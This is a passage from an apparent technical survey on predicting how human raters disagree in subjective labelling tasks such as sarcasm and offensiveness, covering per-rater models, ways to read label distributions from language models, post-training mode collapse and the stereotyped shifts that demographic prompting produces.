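| System | Sarcasm, Wasserstein | Irony, Manhattan | Sarcasm, error per rater | Irony, error per rater |
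|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.300 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 0.213 | 0.311 |
| LPI-RIT | 1.451 | 0.540 | 0.331 | 0.324 |
| Most frequent answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.316 |

On sarcasm, the best systems did far better than the baseline. Individual irony labels were much harder to predict, and only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline, with 27 fewer wrong labels per thousand. LPI-RIT did worse than the baseline on both datasets.

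A model doesn't always need information about the raters to predict the distribution of their labels. On irony, a team called PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place, with a Manhattan distance of 0.428, without using any information about raters. It trained several multilingual models directly on the Manhattan distance and averaged their predictions. On the two small datasets, a BERT-based system called twinhter predicted individual raters' labels best. It had hundreds of labels from each of the four raters, along with the reasons they gave.

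Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of Opt-ICL one at a time to find out what it depended on.

| Version of Opt-ICL | Sarcasm, Wasserstein | Irony, Manhattan | Sarcasm, error per rater | Irony, error per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| Only one past label | 0.851 | 0.448 | 0.185 | 0.305 |
| No demographics | 0.751 | 0.430 | 0.156 | 0.295 |
| No fine-tuning on the dataset | 0.963 | 0.486 | 0.191 | 0.316 |

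Cutting each rater's history to one label made every score clearly worse. For individual irony labels, the longer history accounts for more than half of the system's lead over the baseline. For the distribution of sarcasm scores it accounts for only a quarter, since a model can achieve most of its performance by reading the reply and knowing how people usually rate such replies. Fine-tuning on the dataset mattered at least as much as the history. It also teaches the model how to use a history, so the two work together.

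Removing demographics from Opt-ICL made no significant difference on sarcasm, where the data include only age and gender, and a slight difference on irony. McMaster's smaller model did gain from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. It did not use raters' past labels, so demographics may have provided some of the information that Opt-ICL got from those labels.

### When averaging hides a minority

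Predicting individuals does not guarantee better results on contested items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three raters each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT on majority labels, on soft labels, and on individual labels with a separate head for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts. To get a single answer from the heads, they averaged the probabilities and took the most likely label.

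| Accuracy | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Contested "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Neither soft labels nor separate heads closed the gap between unanimous and contested posts, and separate heads widened it from 22 to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues report that on contested posts, about 70% of all three models' predictions followed the majority and 30% matched a dissenting rater. The accuracy figures suggest that the majority share was between 55% and 58%, and that the remaining predictions matched no rater.

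Separate heads made the model less overconfident. When it misclassified a post that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

The way Muhumuza and colleagues combined the heads may explain part of the failure. Suppose that 16 of the 106 heads give a post a 90% chance of being hate speech, while the other 90 heads give it 10%. The average is

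(16 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1) / 106 = 0.22

so the model's single answer is "not hate speech", although the 16 heads had learned their raters' view. If two of the post's three actual raters belong to the 16, averaging over just those three gives 0.63 and the opposite answer.

Even a builder who keeps the 0.22 loses information, because the average would be the same if all 106 heads gave the post a 22% chance. The two cases differ in how far the heads disagree. Write q_r for rater r's predicted probability of "hate speech" and p for the average over all raters. Then

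p(1 − p) = average of q_r(1 − q_r) + variance of q_r

The first term on the right measures the uncertainty in the model's predictions for each person, and the second measures how much those predictions differ between people. In the example, the terms are 0.09 and 0.08, which add up to 0.17. If every head predicted 22%, the second term would be zero. Reporting the second term alongside the average prevents the average from hiding a minority who consistently disagree with the other raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also estimated uncertainty from their multi-rater model, and found that their estimates tracked human disagreement better than traditional ones did.

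Muhumuza and colleagues suggest testing *jury learning*, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that lets the builder choose whose predicted votes count. A moderation team could, for example, give more weight to members of the group that a post attacks. The researchers couldn't try this because HateXplain has no demographic data on its raters.

They conclude that projects have to address the problem earlier, when they collect labels, for example by replacing the three categories with a graded scale. Their experiment supports this less strongly than they claim. It tested only one way of combining the heads and mostly scored the result against the majority label, so it doesn't show how well each head predicted its own rater. Their evidence on why raters disagree is more useful. Raters marked the words that justified their labels, and those who chose different labels marked largely the same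 words. This suggests that the raters read the posts alike but used different thresholds for the labels, a difference that even simple rater vectors can represent.

### Raters who often disagree

The people whose views a majority label discards are also the hardest to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more with others, measured by the average share of other raters who gave the same text a different label. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) found the same for a model with rater vectors, on a task about how sentences relate to each other.

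Some of these raters may be careless, and no model can predict random answers. But raters who consistently disagree with the majority can also be hard to predict, because the shared parts of a model learn mostly from everyone else.

Modelling individuals reduces the disadvantage. Mokhberian and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between the quarter of raters who agreed least with the majority and everyone else. On toxic tweets, the gap was 20 points with majority labels, 4 with separate heads and 5 with rater vectors. On irony, it shrank only from 14 points to 12.

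Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant sign that algorithms do worse for people who gave fewer labels. This is compatible with the result that Opt-ICL needs a rater's past labels, because they compared different people within a dataset, while Sorensen and Choi took labels away from the same people. Also, none of the 15 algorithms that Lowmanstone and colleagues tested was a language model given past labels in a prompt, and their 46 datasets did not include the sarcasm corpus or MultiPICo.

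### Evidence about a person instead of a group

A model told only that a rater is seventy must rely on what it has learned about seventy-year-olds. Adding 29 of the rater's sarcasm scores gives it evidence of whether this person recognises dry remarks. Past labels therefore remove much of the need to guess from group membership, and such guessing is how demographic prompting can introduce stereotypes. Opt-ICL predicted individual sarcasm scores equally well without demographics, so a builder with enough past labels can leave age and gender out of the prompt with little loss of accuracy.

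Individual predictions can also describe a group without treating its members as alike. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a builder who knows the raters' demographics could average DisCo's predictions over the members of one group. The average would be based on the labels those people chose, and the builder could see how much they differ from one another.

A rater's past labels only partly protect against stereotyped outputs. Mokhberian and colleagues caution that a model learns each rater's perspective through a language model that has its own biases, so the learned perspective may differ from the real one. When the rater's history is short, the model also relies more on general patterns from its training. The history can contain the rater's prejudices, which an accurate model will reproduce. The competition measured only how closely predictions matched labels, so it provides no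 direct evidence that past labels reduce stereotyped outputs.

### New raters, cost and privacy

Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new rater's labels. Leonardelli and colleagues expect this to be critical in practice. A model with a separate head for each rater has none for a new rater, and a model with rater vectors has to learn a new vector. A prompted model still needs labels from the new rater, but it can use them without retraining.

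Labels on a few well-chosen items may be enough to start predicting how a new rater will label others. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that even a small number of labels on highly controversial texts could clearly improve on a general model. Labels on such texts reveal more about a rater. Suppose two types of rater are equally common, and 90% of one type but only 20% of the other would call a certain reply sarcastic. If a new rater calls it sarcastic, the chance that they belong to the first type rises from 50% to 82%. If both types almost always called the reply sarcastic, the new rater's label would reveal almost nothing about their type.

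Heads and vectors add little computation when a model runs, because the encoder processes each text once for all raters. Opt-ICL processes a long prompt for every pair of text and rater. Predicting the 18,693 irony labels in the test set took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds per label. At that speed, predicting how all 74 English raters would judge one new reply takes more than five minutes. Sorensen and Choi had not optimised the system much and expect that storing the repeated parts of prompts could make it faster.

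An accurate model of an individual also creates a privacy risk, since it can predict what that person would find funny or offensive in texts they never agreed to judge. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to misrepresent a society's opinions. The builder can delete a rater's history from a prompt on request, but a fine-tuned model's weights may retain traces of it. Raters therefore need to know before they start labelling that a model will learn to predict their individual judgements.

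## Getting a spread of judgements out of a language model

A prompted language model can predict how people would label a reply even when the builder has no rater's history to show it. The builder can easily get a single label by asking the model whether "Wow, what dedication" is sarcastic. To estimate the share of people who would say yes, the builder has to choose how to get a distribution from the model, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice and on the model's training. A *base model* is trained only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers, as with chatbots.

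### Three ways to read the distribution

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends just before the answer, the builder can take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. This needs only one run and has no sampling error, but not every provider makes the probabilities available.

Repeated sampling works with any model. The builder runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers, and the model can write out its reasoning before each one. Ten samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.15 if the model's true probability of giving an answer is 0.6. If the model answers without reasoning first, sampling only approximates its token probabilities, so it has the same faults as reading those probabilities directly and takes more computation.

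The builder can also ask the model for percentages, and it might write "sarcastic 60%, not sarcastic 40%". This takes one run and works with any model that follows instructions. But the model generates these numbers as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these approaches in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first told models to simulate a biased coin and gave the probability of heads in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. Percentages written by the models came much closer, and so did a written sequence of 30 flips, which is a way of sampling within a single response.

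They then used survey questions and ratings of interest in books, with prompts that named a group such as Democrats. The table gives the average total variation distance (half the Manhattan distance) from the group's real answers.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.469 |
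| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

The raw token probabilities scored worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would score 0.363. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which flattens the distribution. A temperature of 3 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.82. Temperature scaling greatly improved GPT-4's token probabilities but barely improved Llama's. Some of the error in the written sequences is due to chance, since even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

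Ni and colleagues compared percentages with sampling on labelling tasks closer to sarcasm, using five datasets covering hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot replies. They tested 60 setups, combining five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without labelled examples, and the two methods of reading the distribution. Percentages were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on highly contested ones. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, with percentages doing better only 28.3% of the time.

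The comparison was uneven, however, because the sampling method collected ten answers to a prompt that asked for the *most likely* human label. A model that correctly estimated a 60–40 split in favour of "sarcastic" should give that answer all ten times. The result is a good reason not to treat repeated majority guesses as a distribution, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if each prompt asked for one person's answer.

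A similar prompt can make a model's writing more varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes asking a model for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then sampling one according to those probabilities.

### Why training towards one answer narrows the spread

Developers often train a chat model to maximise a reward while a penalty keeps it near the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the best possible solution to this problem. If the base model gives answer y the probability p_base(y), and r(y) is its reward, the trained model's probability is

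p(y) = p_base(y) exp(β r(y)) / Σ_j p_base(j) exp(β r(j))

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded one by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer the answer "sarcastic" and the base model gives both answers equal probability. A standard reward model would score "sarcastic" higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model outputs "sarcastic" 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With β = 10, it produces that answer 98% of the time, so the optimisation almost eliminates the minority answer even though the reward model represented the split correctly.

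Rewarding a model for verifiably correct answers has the same effect. Suppose a model says "sarcastic" with probability q and earns 1 point whenever it matches a randomly chosen rater, 60% of whom say "sarcastic". Its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy on the same labels would be lowest at q = 0.6. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is why outputs keep converging even when developers tune the training carefully. A penalty for leaving the base model preserves some variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it costs accuracy on the training tasks.

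One-sided training can also make other views harder to recover with a prompt. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday dilemmas, always towards one side of a cultural divide such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly failed to give the other side's answer even when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. They mostly could no longer tell which answer belonged to that side. A little extra training on matching answers to sides raised one model from near zero to over 90% at both recognising and following either side, though it still largely favoured its trained side by default. Commercial training mixes many goals, so the loss may be smaller there.

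*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on ordinary models by comparing 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets. Tuning improved the match with human answers by up to 40 points out of 100 where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement rose, and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. Beyond that point, the base models were better. A three-to-two split, like the one over the late-night report, is well past it.

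Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but percentages from tuned ones, so their comparison changes both the model and the method of measurement. They also attribute the narrowing to reverse KL divergence, which reward training minimises. That can't be the whole explanation, because the direction of the divergence matters only when a model can't match its target exactly, and a language model can give any probabilities to "yes" and "no". A simpler cause, suggested by the formula above, is that a large β makes the target itself too sharp.

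Further training does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can vary either less or more than the human data, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct the spread in both cases.

### Reasoning models on contested items

Ni and colleagues tested whether training on verifiable answers, such as solutions to maths problems, harms predictions of disagreement. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in its series with chat models built on the same base models. All the models gave their predictions as percentages. On highly contested items, the models trained on verifiable answers predicted better than the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Prompting the chat models to reason step by step produced better predictions than direct answers in 70% of comparisons.

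The win rates don't show how large the differences were, so the table gives the error in the predicted share of "yes", averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes, for contested items only.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model, step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Trained on verifiable answers | 0.25 | 0.26 |

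Without examples, the models trained on verifiable answers did slightly better than chat models answering directly. They look poor mainly in comparison with step-by-step prompting. All the averages are also weak in absolute terms. The minority on these items was at least a third of the raters, so always predicting 50% would never be off by more than 0.17.

On randomly chosen items, the models trained on verifiable answers were closer to the human distribution in 62% of comparisons. More confident predictions would produce this combination of results, since confidence helps when raters agree and hurts when they split. The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while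 the chat model's reasoning considered people with different backgrounds.

Longer reasoning did not fix this. Forcing the models to keep reasoning when they were about to stop brought no significant gain on contested items. Hu and colleagues also found no benefit from extra reasoning, and step-by-step prompting slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score. Reasoning is therefore worth trying on a chat model but can't be relied on.

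Small models trained on human labels remained highly competitive. ModernBERT, a descendant of BERT, had an average error of 0.16 on the contested items. Unlike the prompted models, it needed thousands of labelled items.

### Spectrum Tuning

Opt-ICL, which won the 2025 competition, started from a model trained with the method from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The method teaches a base model to infer a distribution from a description and a few examples. Its training data cover more than 90 tasks. Many of the training sequences contain one person's answers, while others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in the same form, or draws from a random process.

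Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a source, such as one rater's sarcasm scores, and put its examples in random order.
2. Write a description of the task, followed by the examples, each with its input (if any) and its output. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the outputs only, and update the model.

If z is the description and the examples are pairs of an input x and an output y, the loss is

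L = −Σ_j log p(y_j | z, x_1, y_1, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j)

The model learns to cover the whole range of plausible answers from the first output, because it has only the description to go on. If there is no description, the first output doesn't count towards training. From later outputs, the model learns to adjust to the source. It sees the data only once, so it has little chance to memorise single answers and does best by learning how often each one occurs.

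Sorensen and colleagues first measured how standard instruction tuning affects this ability, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with the base models and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting people's chatbot preferences, which is close to the aim of such tuning. On eight tests of general ability, where each question has one right answer, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

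They then trained the three base models with Spectrum Tuning and tested them on new data sources. The table gives averages over the three families. The first column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions, most of which came from human answers. The second is the number of different valid outputs the models produced in 100 attempts from a description alone.

| Version | Divergence (lower is better) | Different valid outputs |
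|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 36.7 |

Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning improved the match to the target distribution in 10 of 21 cases and worsened it in 1. The tuned models put over 90% of the probability on valid answers, while the base models put about half. Accuracy mostly returned to the base models' level, with no clear difference in 10 of 15 comparisons.

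On these new sources, the instruction-tuned models' average accuracy was only about 2% below that of the spectrum-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models' main fault was extreme confidence in their answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured this confidence through token probabilities, the method that works worst for such models, so asking for percentages instead might have narrowed the gap in the table.

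The damage also seems to be reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models, the divergence was again 0.069. The resulting models do worse on general tasks than ordinary instruction-tuned models and often ignore specific requests, such as a request for an answer in five words. All the tests used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

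### Averaging several predictions

A builder who can't retrain a model can use more computation on each prediction. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B predict the full distribution of judgements for each item ten times. They either averaged the ten predictions or used *best-of-N*, keeping the prediction whose reasoning a second model graded highest.

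Averaging improved the match on all four competition datasets. For sarcasm, it lowered the Wasserstein distance from 1.00 to 0.91, while best-of-N gave 1.01. Using the human labels to choose the best of the ten predictions would have given 0.51, so the ten often included a good prediction that the grader didn't select.

The error of an averaged prediction is never larger than the average error of the individual predictions. If 60% of raters say "sarcastic" and two predictions of that share are 0.9 and 0.4, they are off by 0.3 and 0.2, but their average of 0.65 is off by only 0.05. The gain is largest when the predictions fall on both sides of the truth. If every prediction is too high, averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

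The same best-of-N method raised the rate of correct answers on two sets of maths problems by 14% and 18%. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that reasoning about disagreement is vaguer and therefore harder to grade. It was also about ten times shorter than the reasoning on the harder maths problems. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the models' training rewarded precise arguments about maths and code but not about how people differ.

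Their averaged predictions came fifth of 15 in the competition, with a distance of 0.928 on the sarcasm test set, compared with 0.746 for Opt-ICL. Qwen3 had seen none of the training labels. Stated distributions also need checking before use, because 14% of those for the 11-point paraphrase scale broke the required format, often by not adding up to 1.

### Votes from different models

The strongest evidence that language models can reproduce human disagreement comes from *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026). Student assistants labelled the kind of solidarity or hostility towards migrants that each passage expressed. The researchers then treated Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5 and gpt-oss-120B as a panel with one vote each.

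The panel's votes had a total variation distance of 0.49 from the human labels. Two random groups of the human raters were 0.45 apart, and single models were 0.57 to 0.59 from the human labels. Shuffling the predictions between passages raised the distance to 0.75, so the panel's votes depended on the text. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement.

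Part of the panel's lead over single models comes from the set-up, because each single model had to put all its probability on one label, while the panel could split its three votes. A good model could also score below the human figure, because splitting a few raters into two groups makes both groups' distributions noisy. The result concerns differences *between* models, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that each model's own spread is too narrow.

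The three models also shared many mistakes. When the panel's majority was wrong, all three models were wrong two-thirds of the time. The panel chose "mixed" for 31% of the passages that most raters had called mixed, while individual raters did so 42% of the time.

Kostikova and colleagues corrected such errors in their totals with a sample of human labels. If g_i is the predicted human distribution for passage i, Y_i the real one and π_i the chance that people labelled the passage, the corrected value is

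g_i + (R_i / π_i)(Y_i − g_i)

where R_i is 1 for passages that people labelled and 0 for the rest. Dividing by π_i lets each labelled passage stand in for similar unlabelled ones. With human labels for about a fifth of the passages, this cut the typical error in each decade's share of the four main labels from 0.077 to 0.042. It improves averages over many texts but doesn't give a reliable distribution for any single joke.

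Other work supports using different models instead of different prompts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that telling models to imitate particular experts produced little variation, while models from different providers varied much more. Even so, a panel of different models is less diverse than a group of people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on ethical questions about 88% of the time, but the commonsense principles cited by leading models overlapped more (0.69) than those cited by human raters (0.42).

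### Evidence from newer models

Most of these results come from older models. Meister and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, the best model in *SimBench* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ni and colleagues used models from around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. The reasons reward training narrows the spread don't depend on a model's age, but the size of the effect may have changed.

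Few tests cover models from late 2026, and most of them don't measure how well a model reproduces the spread of human judgements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) sorts items by how far human raters agreed and tests Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on them. But the items are summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes, and the study compares each model with a single pooled label, not with the distribution of human ratings.

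Two other studies from 2026 do measure distributions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) confirms that most general-purpose models match people better when they state percentages than when researchers sample their answers. Models trained on data from behavioural experiments tend to match people better when sampled, so the best method depends on the model's training. One of these models, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages.

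Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, sampled 40 answers from each of four models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments, with 28 possible emotions. The newest models were GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small. The correlation between human and model entropy was 0.20 to 0.24 for all four, compared with 0.47 for a RoBERTa model trained on labels from the same dataset. Raising the temperature moved the distributions slightly closer to the human ones but did little to help GPT-5.4-mini identify the comments people disagreed on.

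A correction fitted to human labels helped more. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues learned a curve that converts the model's rate into the human rate. This lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence by about 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% for Llama 3.1, but raised it slightly for Qwen3. After correction, the divergences ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, still far above RoBERTa's 0.30.

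## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A builder may want to know how women over 60 would rate the reply "Wow, what dedication" but have no ratings from them. The builder can then use demographic prompting, which puts a profile such as "You are a woman. You are 60 to 69 years old" before the question.

The appeal of asking a model to answer as a member of a group is mostly practical, because recruiting people from one particular group takes time and money, and some groups are small. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, collected about 15 judgements per comment from non-binary Americans, whereas an existing dataset had 55 per comment from women. A prompt costs the same for every group. But the model's estimate is only useful if the group's members answer differently from other people and the model has learned how their answers differ.

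### From a group's average to one person's view

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of wrongly applying a group's average to every member. White raters are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

Even a wide gap between groups can explain little of the variation in individual answers. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find a joke offensive, and a panel has equal numbers of both. Guessing "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man will be wrong 40% of the time. The individual answers have a variance of 0.25, and the gap between the groups accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of it, or 4%. The other 96% is variation among people of the same gender.

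In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed which tweets people label as sexist. The labellers' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweet mattered far more.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether information about raters' demographic groups helps a model predict individual raters' labels. They started from the design with a separate output head for each rater and added a layer shared by all raters in the same group. As a control, they assigned raters to random groups of the same sizes. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 raters, about 22 per rater. For women's labels, the macro-F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. They found no significant gain for any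 gender, age, education or sexual orientation group.

The model in this experiment already had labels from every rater, so group membership could add little information. Demographics might still help predict the labels of people who have never labelled anything.

### What a model learns from raters' profiles

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment into a collection called DEMO. It contains 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, with each rater's age, gender, race and education in a common format. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's profile, an arbitrary rater number, or both.

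When the same raters appeared in the training and test data, profiles improved predictions on all five tasks. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and adding profiles to the ID numbers brought no substantial gain. For raters who were not in the training data, predictions made with profiles were barely better than those made from the text alone.

The model had apparently used the profiles to recognise individual raters. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her as precisely as an ID number would. The researchers checked this by separating raters with unique profiles from those with common ones. Profiles helped most with the first group and brought no consistent gain for the second.

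Model builders can easily misread such a result, because demographics will seem to help if the test set contains the same people as the training set, even when the model has learned nothing about groups. Testing on raters kept entirely out of training avoids this mistake. But the finding may not hold everywhere. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than rater ID numbers did.

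### Whom a model matches by default

Most people who use demographic prompting don't train the model on any ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this approach in September 2026 on three DEMO tasks. Raters had judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, each on a five-point scale. The researchers removed the smallest groups, which left 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts from 971 people.

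The researchers tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, eleven were instruction-tuned versions of those models, and one was available only in instruction-tuned form. Each model rated the texts with no profile, with one trait and with two traits. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the five answers with the real ratings from each group, using the similarity score based on the Wasserstein distance.

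When given no profile, the models matched the answers of white and college-educated raters best overall. On average, base models were more similar to white raters than to Black raters by 0.089, and instruction-tuned models by 0.047. A five-point scale has four steps, so a gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability one step further from Black raters' answers.

Some of this gap arises because fewer Black raters judged each text, and a distribution based on one or two people is harder to match. When the researchers kept only one random rating per group for each text, most of the base models' gap disappeared. The instruction-tuned models' gap also shrank, but they all still matched white raters better than Black raters.

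When a prompt names no group, which group's ratings a model comes closest to also depends on the task. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, but on offensiveness nine of them were closest to raters with a high-school education or less. The models were almost equally close to men and women. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude were also closer to younger raters. Their distance from raters' offensiveness scores grew by 0.01 points with each year of the rater's age, or 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

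### What changes when the prompt names a group

Naming a group improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, made no difference to two and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines gains and losses. For base models, naming the group improved the match for every group. For instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for white raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but worsened it for Asian raters, women, people with a graduate degree, and Black raters. The loss was largest for Black raters, at 0.033.

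Most of the harm from adding a profile was in offensiveness ratings, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for both women and Asian raters. A loss of 0.074 equals moving 30% of the probability one step further away. On intimacy, similarity clearly fell only for Black raters, by 0.018, and on politeness it did not fall for any minority group. Larger models matched raters better overall, but they gained no more from a profile than small ones did.

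These results rely on token probabilities, which describe instruction-tuned models poorly, as the comparisons with stated percentages showed. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mode accuracy, which uses only the most likely answer. The effect was in the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups, so overconfidence doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers did not test whether the models would do better if asked for percentages.

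### Shifts that the group's ratings don't support

To find out why the match got worse, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model's shift with the real group deviation. The table gives three of their results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real deviation | Shift, base models | Shift, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
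| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |

Women's offensiveness ratings were practically the same as everyone else's, so a model that reproduced them accurately would not change its ratings when told to answer as a woman. The instruction-tuned models raised theirs by 0.039. This increase must come from what the models associate with the word "woman", presumably that women take offence more easily. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* describes a sample of 1,000 ratings from the same source in which men found the comments slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 versus 1.58 out of 5).

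For Black raters, the models shifted in the right direction but overshot the real difference by about half. For Asian raters, they shifted in the wrong direction. All three shifts fit the definition of a stereotyped output, because each follows a general expectation about the group further than the group's ratings support.

However, the result for Asian raters is weaker evidence than it looks. The models rated the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average, compared with 0.58), and naming almost any group raised their ratings. The next table removes this general increase by subtracting one group's figures from another's, using Occhipinti and colleagues' numbers.

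| Difference between groups | Real | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus white | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Asian minus white | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness, Black minus white | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus white | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

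The instruction-tuned models got the difference between Asian and white raters' politeness ratings nearly right. But they predicted that Black raters would find the emails less polite than white raters did, when Black raters actually found them more polite. The similarity score did not show this error because the general upward shift in the predictions brought them closer to everyone's ratings.

The same effect explains part of the base models' success. They overestimated offensiveness when the prompt named no group, and naming one usually lowered their ratings, which improved the match regardless of the group. They reproduced the gap between Black and white raters on offensiveness almost exactly, but they too produced a gap between women and men that was absent from the human ratings.

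Across the instruction-tuned and base models, the change in average rating strongly predicted the change in similarity. On offensiveness the correlation was −0.93, so the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became. The effect of a profile depended on whether the shift in ratings happened to correct the model's existing error.
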